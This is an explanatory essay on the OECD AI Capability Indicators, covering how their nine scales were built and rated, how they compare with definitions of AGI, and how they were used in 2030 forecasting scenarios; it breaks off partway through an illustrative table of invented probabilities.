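# The OECD AI Capability Indicators as an alternative to "AGI" in forecasting

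## Why "AGI" is hard to forecast, and what the OECD proposed instead

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that compare the abilities of artificial intelligence with those of people. Six concern mental and social abilities: language; problem solving; creativity; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; and metacognition and critical thinking. The other three are vision, the manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability (level 5). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, released a trial ("beta") version on 3 June 2025 with a report for governments, *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The report placed the best AI systems of late 2024 between levels 2 and 3.

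The indicators describe AI one ability at a time. Public forecasts more often focus on a single date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that matches people across the full range of abilities.

### One word, several targets

The word "roughly" causes the difficulty. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine definitions and proposed a scale in their place. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The scale includes the ability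 to learn new skills but excludes physical tasks. A system qualifies for a level once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody uses it for them.

Morris and colleagues then placed other people's definitions of AGI on their ladder, and the levels varied widely. OpenAI's threshold fits "Exceptional" best. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised an older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which fits "Competent". Two other researchers had argued that the chatbots of mid-2023 were already AGI, which fits "Emerging".

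Two forecasters can agree on every technical fact and still give different dates for AGI. Suppose both expect AI to match the median skilled adult at most desk work in 2028 and the top one per cent in 2033, and both expect employers to need until 2045 to reorganise around it. If one defines AGI as the "Competent" level, that forecaster would answer 2028. The other, using the definition in OpenAI's charter, would answer 2033, or 2045 if "outperform humans at work" means that AI is actually doing the work.

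Forecasters often appear to disagree about AGI when they are predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is dating the first appearance of a capability and the economist its effect on society. After American manufacturing began to adopt electricity, the productivity gains took two to four decades to show across the sector. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the length of the lag for AI is disputed.

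In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI describes a state of the world rather than an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test of the system can settle. The meaning of "economically valuable work" also changes as machines take over tasks, because the price of those tasks falls and people shift to other work.

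Forecasts can vary widely with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

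Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of about 70 years, and the different definitions may not explain all of it. The occupations group had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered adoption, although they were told to consider feasibility. The form of the question made a large difference even within the tasks group. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A more precise definition would therefore solve only part of the problem. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that people with similar training, the same data and the same definition still disagree widely about dates.

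The differences between definitions of AGI once hardly mattered. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that if AI had improved smoothly, say from the level of a preschool child to that of a PhD graduate, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, it has improved unevenly, so it can meet one definition years before another.

### The OECD's case for separate scales

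Uneven progress is also central to the OECD's argument. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), the chapter that sets out the OECD's reasoning, describes the language models of the time as strong in breadth of factual knowledge but weak in formal reasoning. The OECD expects such contrasts to persist, even in a hypothetical AGI. If so, a single verdict on "how close AI is" leaves out what a government most needs to know, which is how well AI performs on the specific abilities relevant to its plans. Those abilities differ between, for example, a ministry planning for care homes and one planning for tax offices.

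AI researchers already measure abilities separately with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of test tasks. The OECD objects that hardly anyone outside the field can interpret the scores. *From PISA to AI* (2025), a blog post by the OECD project's team, gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which scored 0.893 on a test called MMLU-Pro. An education official cannot tell from that number whether the model could manage a rowdy classroom, and according to the OECD, even specialists are unsure how such results carry over to real situations. Benchmarks with no human comparison also become outdated quickly because new systems soon surpass them.

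The OECD describes human abilities as "relatively fixed over time", so a scale that runs up to human ability should keep its meaning until AI passes the top, however fast AI systems change. This is an advantage over measuring AI against "economically valuable work", which shifts with the economy. But it is still unclear which humans AI should be compared with. The OECD concedes that some of its scales use average people as the standard and others use experts, so an ambiguity that Morris and colleagues found in definitions of AGI recurs in the individual scales.

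The OECD also had a political motive. Leaders of technology companies were announcing that AGI was near, and governments had no independent way to check. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a company that declares one of its systems to be AGI stands to gain a higher valuation, customers and talent. The European Union's AI Act had also made regular monitoring of AI capabilities a legal duty. The OECD offered to do the checking, arguing that it is accountable to the public and has long experience of comparing skills across countries. How independent its checks can be depends on the evidence, and in 2025 much of that still came from the benchmarks that the OECD had found inadequate, with expert judgement filling the gaps.

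Labour economists already had an alternative, which was to ask which work tasks AI can do rather than which occupations it will affect. The AI company Anthropic used this approach in its Economic Index, which matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to entries in O\*NET, the American database of occupations and their tasks. The OECD objects that a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many to survey, and that most tasks mix several abilities which AI may affect quite differently. Placing a tile on a roof takes both vision and manipulation, and an advance in one is of little use to a robot that lacks the other. Anthropic's data were also limited to what people do with a chatbot.

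Nine abilities are few enough to track together, but they don't correspond directly to jobs, because no employer pays for "vision" as such. To draw conclusions about jobs, an analyst has to work out which levels each occupation requires and compare them with the levels AI has reached. Even this comparison covers only what is technically possible, and the OECD leaves cost, regulation and ethics to further analysis.

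The scales let forecasters ask which level AI will reach in language or object manipulation by 2030, instead of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters who disagree can then see which capabilities they disagree about. As of June 2025, the OECD had not yet used the scales this way. It had rated only capabilities that researchers had already demonstrated, and it planned to have expert groups start looking in 2026 for likely breakthroughs in the field's research plans.

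### What the OECD says about AGI

The OECD's proposal leaves room for the term "AGI". It divides AI capability into separate scales, but presents them together as a potential framework for defining and measuring AGI, and calls level 5 on all of them "a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence".

The definition has two implications that the OECD does not spell out. First, if AGI requires level 5 on all nine scales, it arrives only when the slowest scale reaches that level, and the chance of AGI by a given year can be no higher than the chance for the least likely scale. An AGI date alone therefore doesn't show when the other eight scales would reach level 5. Second, the bar is higher than the one Morris and colleagues set, because the nine scales include manipulation and robotic intelligence. If software matched people at all mental work while robots remained clumsy, it would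 count as AGI under their definition but not under the OECD's. Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, the OECD describes AGI as matching human "cognitive and social abilities", which does not obviously require robots, so its position is a little unsettled.

The OECD considers Morris and colleagues' top level, a system that "outperforms 100% of humans", abstract and hard to measure. The criticism is fair, because Morris and colleagues supply no test and do not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must master. But the OECD's own level 5 was open to a similar complaint in 2025, since many of the upper levels had no adequate test.

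The OECD is less convincing when it suggests that governments can weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence instead of conjecture where level 5 remains out of reach. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI may become dangerous in cybersecurity or biology before it is AGI on any definition. None of the nine scales covers either field, so modest levels on them would be poor grounds for reassurance.

### Whether to keep the word at all

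*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than the OECD and argues that the field should stop organising itself around AGI. The paper is about what researchers should aim for, but much of its argument also applies to forecasting. It argues that a shared word creates an illusion of consensus, because people believe they agree on a goal when they use the same name for it. It also argues that vague goals lead to claims nobody can refute, and that the choice of which abilities matter is treated as technical when it is partly political and ethical. Its most telling example is a December 2024 press report about an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a very different definition from the one in OpenAI's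 charter.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people. They also consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. They grant that Morris and colleagues have cleared up some of the confusion, and that others might do better still. But they argue that people like the term because it promises one unifying vision, which is hard to reconcile with many specific goals, and that "intelligence" and "generality" carry utopian and dystopian associations that even a careful definition won't remove.

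The OECD indicators partly address these criticisms. They describe nine abilities, which is far more specific than using one undefined word. But every scale ends at full human equivalence, and choosing to measure the abilities that people use at work is also a value judgement, though a defensible one.

The best reason to keep a summary term is that some consequences depend on a combination of abilities. As long as AI lacks one ability that a job requires, the employer still needs a person to supply it. When the last such gap closes, that reason for employing people disappears in many occupations at once. The nine levels contain this information, but readers have to know to look for it, whereas a word for the point at which no gaps remain draws their attention to it. Morris and colleagues defend the concept on similar grounds, saying that people use it to mark the stage at which AI could replace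 labour widely and at which some expect extreme risks.

Toner accepts that people need to talk about such turning points, but suggests they name the one they mean, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer depends on humans for energy and chips. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any capability threshold brings sudden effects, because businesses and institutions take decades to absorb a technology. This disagreement is factual, so changing the terms won't settle it.

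Later work has tended to break general intelligence into separate abilities while keeping AGI as an overall concept. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and computes one overall score, 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) retains AGI as the milestone within a framework of cognitive abilities. But two systems can both score 57% overall and lack entirely different abilities. The OECD has no such score. Its summary applies only when all nine indicators are at level 5, so it can't hide differences between them, which seems safer for forecasting.

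### A project from education research

The design of the indicators owes a lot to the OECD's work on testing human skills. The OECD's AI and Future of Skills team, led by Stuart Elliott, is part of its Centre for Educational Research and Innovation. The team's colleagues have run PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, for 25 years. For a study that preceded the indicators, the OECD asked experts whether computers could pass the literacy and numeracy tests in PIAAC, the equivalent survey for adults. Those tests cover a small part of what people do at work, and they were written for humans.

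An OECD team developed the indicators over five years with help from more than 50 outside experts. The OECD's *AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (2025) includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which the team left out of the beta release. The team's long-term goal is "a PISA for AI", a set of tests that would measure machines as systematically as PISA measures pupils. In June 2025 it had developed the scales but not yet these tests.

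## How experts built the nine scales and rated AI in November 2024

The OECD had no tests of its own, so it relied on specialists to write the scales and rate AI on them. Thirty-two experts, mainly computer scientists and psychologists, are credited with the nine scales. Fourteen of them worked on the social interaction scale, while the manipulation scale and the knowledge, learning and memory scale had one author each. In late 2024, another 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the work. Some considered whether the whole framework covered enough, and others checked individual scales in their own field.

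The OECD lists the weaknesses that the review found, without saying who raised them. Besides the missing tests and the shifting human standard, they include overlaps between the scales and a failure to account for several AI systems working together. In its technical report, the OECD responds to early feedback from computer scientists and policymakers. The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai probably wrote the draft consciousness scale in that report, since the OECD thanks him as a developer of the indicators but he is not named as an author of any of the nine scales. The OECD left the consciousness scale out of the release, which matters for its possible definition of AGI because a machine could reach level 5 on all nine scales without being conscious.

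### How AI earns a level

Each scale combines several dimensions, or features that make a task harder for AI. For manipulation, these include the type of movement, the shape and material of the object, the clutter around it and the time available. The levels describe different kinds of tasks rather than higher scores on one test. A level-1 robot moves cereal boxes from positions that someone has taught it in advance. A level-2 robot picks up toy blocks from a table and puts them in a container, even if they are placed randomly within a certain area. A typical level-3 task is setting a table, and a typical level-4 task is unloading a dishwasher. A level-5 robot can help a person get dressed.

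According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, an AI system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of the ability described at a level to earn that level. Elsewhere the OECD gives a stricter rule, that AI at a given level can reproduce *all* aspects of the ability up to that level. The two rules give different ratings in borderline cases, and the experts used the more lenient one for at least the language scale.

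The ratings describe the best AI of any type in November 2024. Language models set the level on some scales, and robots or symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules and logic, set it on others. Metacognition, one of the abilities in the table, means keeping track of one's own thinking and knowledge.

| Scale | Rating | Systems behind the rating | What the next level demands |
|---|---|---|---|
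| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Grasp of context, all modalities, some languages with little data |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's social robot AIBO | Reading body language and inferring intentions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners, solvers and model checkers | Reliable work on problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Adapting work to its context and to a changing field |
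| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Evaluating one's own knowledge and using unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Learning step by step from contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Leading computer vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects; improving through feedback |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Handling varied objects in moderately cluttered, changing places |
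| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Multi-step tasks and reliable work with people |

No single system had this capability profile (the nine levels taken together). Language models on their own would have scored lower. The OECD placed them at 3 for language and for knowledge, learning and memory, at 2 for creativity, social interaction and metacognition, and at 1 for problem solving. The profile is therefore less informative than it might seem for an employer who wants one assistant with several abilities. The OECD warns that abilities found in narrow applications may not be easy to combine in one general system.

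### The language scale, level by level

Experts built the language scale around six dimensions. These are a system's handling of meaning (from individual words to style), the modalities it can use (such as text and speech), the number of languages it covers, its access to knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to learn.

The OECD describes a level-1 system as one that matches keywords in text in a single language, has no knowledge of the world and follows rules written by people. Keyword-based web search is the typical task. A level-2 system produces grammatical language, draws on one body of text and works in two modalities, though only in the languages with the most data. Developers may have to redesign and retrain it to improve it. Apple's assistant Siri is at the low end of this level.

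A level 3 system handles meaning reliably. It draws on many bodies of text, shows some logic and social reasoning, and supports most modalities, as well as languages with only modest training data. Developers improve it by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. Scoring essays is a typical task. A level 4 system also interprets context properly, using knowledge on the scale of the whole web, and can hold a dialogue that depends on context. It covers all modalities and some languages with little written material, and it can go through major new versions without significant changes to its architecture. A level 5 system also handles style, tone and humour, and thinks critically about events as they happen. It keeps learning continuously and can learn any language from a small dataset.

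The OECD's experts judged that GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT in late 2024, only just reached level 3. It could not reason analytically in a well-formed way or learn dynamically, and it tended to hallucinate, or present false information as true. They still gave it a 3 because it met most of the other criteria. If they had required every aspect of the level, they would have rated it 2.

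One of these weaknesses, the lack of continuous learning, should not have counted at level 3. That level requires only learning through fine-tuning, which the OECD lists among the strengths of language models, while continuous learning belongs to levels 4 and 5. A single number cannot show such differences between the six dimensions. The wording also differs between chapters. The full scale requires "some forms" of logical and social reasoning at level 3, but the summary table credits AI at this level with "advanced" reasoning of both kinds. The commentary just below the table identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck, so an official who read only the table would get too favourable a view of AI.

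### How good the evidence was

Vision had the most systematic evidence. The experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 uses of computer vision, favouring those that did their chosen task fairly robustly. Half performed at level 2, many of the rest at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The experts also rated 32 component abilities, such as locating objects and analysing motion, and found a similar spread. According to the OECD, these ratings drew on the experts' reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists, and ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT is an odd source for judging the state of AI, but the sample of applications supported the same conclusion without it, that level 3 was the highest level at which some systems worked robustly.

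The metacognition team, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, worked from the questions in three benchmarks. One tests whether a model can identify the information a question requires, another whether it can judge if a fact is likely to be knowable, and the third whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. The team estimated how much metacognition and critical thinking each question demanded, then compared language models' performance with those estimates. They used general benchmarks as a contrast, to check that the questions were sensitive to metacognition and not merely hard.

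This design comes closest to the "PISA for AI" that the OECD wants, because it rates the task separately from whoever attempts it. In the chapter that sets out the scales, the OECD says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "generally perform at levels 2-3", but the official rating is 2. The rating may be lower because it requires reliable performance. Both models were also well over a year old by November 2024.

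Other scales had benchmarks mainly for their lower and middle levels. The language team reviewed half of the roughly 40 task types that researchers use to organise the field, and noted that a test's level can change when its designers make it harder. The problem-solving team listed five to ten AI benchmarks at each level, along with human tests that researchers could adapt. Elena Messina, who wrote the manipulation scale, identified 11 benchmark tasks, but none covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. Robotic intelligence had few benchmarks, so its team used published research, competitions, workshops and interviews to find out what researchers in the field agreed on.

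For the knowledge, learning and memory scale, Christian Lebiere worked out what AI systems can store, retrieve and learn by analysing how they are built. He proposed measures of actual performance, such as how accurately a system generalises, but left their development for later. Analysing a model's design can show that it will not learn from new conversations once its training has ended, but is a much weaker way to judge how well it uses the knowledge it already has.

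The social interaction team assessed well-known systems on seven dimensions. Three describe the social setting (having a body, remembering past encounters and having an identity) and four describe skills, such as perceiving other people's feelings and solving social problems. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO had a body, a basic identity and basic social perception, but was worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems. The team rated both at level 2, which is little help in judging which would be more useful in, for example, a care home.

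Creativity had no comprehensive benchmark. Existing measures covered the effectiveness and variety of an AI system's output, which matter only at the lower levels, so the two authors relied on examples. A creativity rating of 3 is therefore much closer to an opinion than a vision rating of 3, although the two look identical in the table. The OECD planned to rely less on such judgement. In 2025 it announced a monthly survey of experts, modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago, and said it would start developing new tests in 2027 for levels that lacked them.

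### What a 2 or a 3 means

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD acknowledges is an indirect result of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that AI was about halfway to human ability in 2024, since the same systems might have received a 1 or a 4 if the experts had drawn the lines elsewhere. A later change of level would be more informative, because it would show that AI had done something the experts considered out of reach when they wrote the description. But that holds only while the descriptions stay the same, and the OECD released them as a beta version so that it could revise them.

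A 3 for vision does not mean the same amount of progress as a 3 for creativity, because each team divided up its own field. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) states the same limit for its own, similar scales. Its levels run from 0 to 5 and roughly follow how many people have the ability. Most adults could meet a level-1 demand, and only a small minority could meet a level-5 demand. Even so, the paper does not treat level 4 on working memory as equivalent to level 4 on understanding other minds.

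The OECD scales have no such common yardstick, and the human standard varies between them. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as people ordinarily do, while level 5 in manipulation means matching "a skilled human" under strict time limits. The standard also changes within the creativity scale, from the creativity of the general population at level 4 to that of "world‑class human creators" at level 5. Hardly anyone could meet the level 5 standard, which includes writing an internationally bestselling autobiography as one example. If level 5 on every scale defines AGI, AGI would have to be far more creative than a typical person but need not see any better than one. The OECD accepts that it needs either a more consistent standard or deliberate reasons for the differences.

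Hernández-Orallo later co-wrote a possible remedy. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that comparing AI with an "average person" or an "expert" reduces a wide range of human performance to a single point. They would define the level of a question by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

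*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A given level would then be equally rare on every scale. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues took results from existing tests, including PISA, and used a language model to estimate how the whole world would have done, allowing for differences in age, schooling and health. They checked such estimates against real results for groups within the tests, and the best versions made small errors, but they could not check the estimates for the world population. They used only text questions, so their method does not yet cover vision or robotics.

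### Where the scales conflict

Separate teams wrote the scales, which can lead to inconsistencies such as their treatment of hallucination. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, AI overcomes hallucination at level 5. The language scale also reserves critical thinking for level 5, but the metacognition scale expects a system to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD says that the experts disagreed about how hard the problem is and that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. It adds, correctly, that hallucination is only one of several obstacles to human-level performance, but the scales remain inconsistent. A forecaster who expects hallucination to be solved by 2030 cannot tell whether to predict a modest advance on the metacognition scale or the top level of the knowledge scale.

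The OECD rated AI at level 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a 2017 program that taught itself to play chess, shogi and Go. It considers language models typical of level 2 because they depend on human-made text and so cannot produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge. AlphaZero's strategies were valuable, novel and surprising, the three qualities at the core of level 3. But the full description also requires a system to apply its skills to new tasks and integrate ideas across domains, which overstates what a board-game program can do. The examples for level 3 include winning an argument in a political debate as well as winning a video game. The OECD is also undecided about generative AI, since it finds surprise "apparent" in recent models and then says that most of them struggle to produce it.

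The rating of 3 is consistent with the OECD's rule of rating the best system of any type, including narrow ones, but that rule makes it a poor guide to creative work in general. Anyone forecasting the effect of AI on writers or designers in 2024 would have done better to start from the rating of 2.

In problem solving, by contrast, the more general systems did not raise the rating. Level 3 covers problems in everyday language, such as the word problems in school examinations. Language models could already attempt these, but the experts judged them too brittle. The OECD says the experts thought the same of the preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in late 2024. They left the reasoning models that followed for a later edition. The OECD describes language models as being at level 3 in how they communicate but closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

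The rating of 2 went instead to symbolic programs that plan deliveries or check hardware and software designs for errors. They outperform people within their narrow domains, but somebody has to translate each problem into formal terms first. Even the 2 is debatable, because planning, scheduling and work with logical constraints all appear in the description of level 1, whereas level 2 requires qualitative reasoning about how a situation could develop. The reliability rule gives the OECD a fair reason to mark down a system that often fails, but it does not explain why a program that cannot read a word problem should rank above one that can read it and sometimes gets it wrong. That ranking would make sense if the kind of problem counted for more than the ability to understand it, but the scale does not state how to weigh the two.

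The examples on the metacognition scale are even harder to reconcile with its levels, because most readers would rank the level 1 example above the one for level 5, the highest level. In the level 5 example, an assistant must find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse, or something similar, and email it to Jason. In the level 1 example, a robot must estimate how long it would take to cook a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests, which involves deciding whether it can replace the cream, get the ingredients and do all the cooking.

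The OECD does not address this example, but its account of the scale suggests an answer. It graded tasks by how much self-monitoring they demand, regardless of how difficult people or AI find them, and it criticises other tests for confusing complexity with metacognition. The assistant has to decide how closely a file name must match, when to give up the search, and whether it has access to the email system. These are metacognitive judgements, but they fall well short of the description of level 5, which covers long-term tasks, trade-offs between goals, and decisions about whether to delegate or abandon a task. Two forecasters could bet on "level 5 in metacognition by 2030" and then disagree about who had won, because one counted an assistant that reliably sends the right file and the other held to the description.

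## How the scales were used to describe AI in 2030

The OECD first used the scales to describe future AI in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI could develop by 2030 and gives each a capability profile. The lead author worked in the OECD's foresight unit, not on the team that built the scales, but that team's leader, Stuart Elliott, advised on how to use the scales. This is a working paper, so its conclusions are the authors' own and not the OECD's official position.

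### How the authors built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues combined a review of research, expert interviews, standard foresight methods (such as mapping the forces behind a trend) and some extrapolation. Their evidence ends in October 2025. They interviewed nine specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. They asked what the best AI systems would reliably do in 2030, what those systems would still fail at and how much human help they would need. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

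The interviewees expected the fastest progress where good data are plentiful and tasks are well defined, as in mathematics and programming. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, long-term planning and open-ended social tasks, where errors build up. They were unsure whether developers could fix AI's weak memory by extending existing methods, and some thought current designs fundamentally limit creativity.

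The four main scenarios preserve this unevenness because they assume that the abilities will keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Robots therefore trail language models in all four. Eight variants show how the profile might look if some abilities moved ahead or fell behind.

### Four profiles and two extremes

| Scale | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | AGI variant | Superintelligence variant |
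|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
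| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best of 2025. It still needs detailed instructions and loses track during long tasks. This could happen if larger models stopped bringing gains, investment collapsed, or researchers found nothing as useful as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper compares this with passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots after rising for three decades. It also gives two reasons to doubt the scenario, which are that five years without any useful new algorithm would break with the past, and that even disappointing returns to scale would bring some improvement.

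In the "Progress Slows" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can finish well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, but it struggles to learn new skills after its release. Robots remain mostly in warehouses, laboratories and other controlled places. The historical parallel is antibiotics, whose discovery slowed after the 1960s, once chemists had found the easy ones. Cost is one reason to expect a slowdown, since each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much computing power as the last. As evidence against a slowdown, Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026.

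In "Progress Continues", AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person about a month, if the work is entirely digital. It learns on the job to some extent, through large working memories, databases of key facts and regular retraining. Some robots work outside factories. This progress would resemble Moore's law, the doubling of computer chips' power roughly every two years over five decades. Developers would probably have room to keep scaling. An estimate used for the scenario suggests that training runs with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 are possible by 2030, when electricity supply would start to limit further growth.

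In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people in most or all mental work and learns continuously, while robots still largely lag behind people in jobs they weren't specially developed for. The parallel is the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell ever faster as new methods arrived. The scenario depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development, and the evidence from 2025 was mixed. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that coding assistants raised developers' output by 26%, while another trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

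### Adding hours to the levels

Hobbs and colleagues also describe each scenario by a task horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. They took their data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In that data, the horizon for software engineering was 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and was doubling about every seven months.

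| Scenario | Assumption about the trend | Software task horizon in mid-2030 (50% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Horizon doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over 1 month |

The "days" in this table are 24 hours long. Eight doublings of seven months each fit between October 2025 and mid-2030, which gives 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes. That is 24 of these days, or more than three months of work at forty hours a week. The upper limit of one month is likewise a calendar month of 43,830 minutes, or over four months of full-time work. A manager who reads "a month" as a month's work would underestimate this limit by a factor of four.

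The time horizons would be five to ten times shorter if they were measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The higher rate matters because few employers would accept an assistant that fails half the time.

Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% in the last row is fairly arbitrary. If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the "Accelerates" scenario would arrive in 2027. With 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. The date therefore varies by ten years depending on an assumption that nobody can yet check. The 10% version also implies an infinite horizon in 2031, because an endless series of such doublings adds up to only 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1). Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by stopping at one month, because they assume the measure breaks down beyond that.

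No formula connects these hours to the levels. The authors used the extrapolations as one input among many, noting that METR's task types do not directly match the nine scales. In "Progress Continues", for example, the horizon for controlling a simulated robot arm grows from under two minutes to two days, while the level for manipulation rises by one. The extrapolations also contain at least one error, since the horizon for scientific questions is longer in "Progress Slows" (over a month) than in "Progress Continues" (a month). The software figures give a useful sense of magnitude, but they are not evidence that problem solving will reach level 3 or 4.

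### What a profile adds to a date

Two variants of "Progress Continues" show the advantage of separate scales. In "Digital-Only AI", manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at level 2 and vision at level 3, while the other six scales match the main scenario. In "Forgetful AI", robots advance as in the main scenario, but knowledge, learning and memory stays at level 3. Weak memory also keeps problem solving at level 3 and social interaction at level 2, because people rely on memory for both.

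Someone who forecasts only the date of AGI would describe both futures as "not by 2030", but a government would prepare for them differently. With Digital-Only AI, a tax office could hand over much of its casework to AI, while a care home would have robots no better than those of 2024. With Forgetful AI, the care home might get robots that cope with somewhat disorderly surroundings but cannot learn and retain a new resident's habits. The tax office would have capable software that struggles whenever a case depends on something the software had to learn after training.

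Most of this information is in the descriptions, and a reader could do without the numbers. The levels are useful mainly because Hobbs and colleagues had to choose one for each of the nine abilities in every scenario, including the abilities that attract little attention. They also make it easy to see where two scenarios differ. But nine scales with five levels allow almost two million profiles (5⁹ = 1,953,125), and Hobbs and colleagues give only twelve, counting the variants, so a government should not assume that AI in 2030 will match one of them.

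Hobbs and colleagues describe AGI as a variant of "Progress Accelerates" in which AI reaches level 5 on every scale, and they present this as one version of AGI among several. The main "Progress Accelerates" scenario is one level lower in both manipulation and robotic intelligence, so it differs from the AGI variant only in physical capabilities. Morris and colleagues, who exclude physical tasks, would already count the main scenario as AGI.

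The superintelligence variant is rated above 5 on seven scales and at 5 on the two physical ones. The scales don't describe anything above level 5, so ">5" means only that AI exceeds that level. The paper describes what this could involve, either doing the same intellectual work as people faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, or doing kinds of intellectual work that people cannot do at all. Forecasters would need a different measure to distinguish a slightly superhuman system from a vastly superhuman one.

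### How robotics can move an AGI forecast

If AGI means level 5 on all nine scales, it can be no more likely by any date than the least likely scale. With *p*₁ to *p*₉ as the chances for the separate scales, the limit is:

*P*(AGI) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*₉)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks robotic intelligence is the least likely of the nine scales to reach level 5, and social interaction the least likely of the seven non-physical scales.

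| By the end of | Chance of level 5 in social interaction (invented) | Chance of level 5 in robotic intelligence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 30% | 5% |
| 2035 | 50% | 15% |
| 2040 | 75% | 35% |
| 2045 | 85% | 50% |

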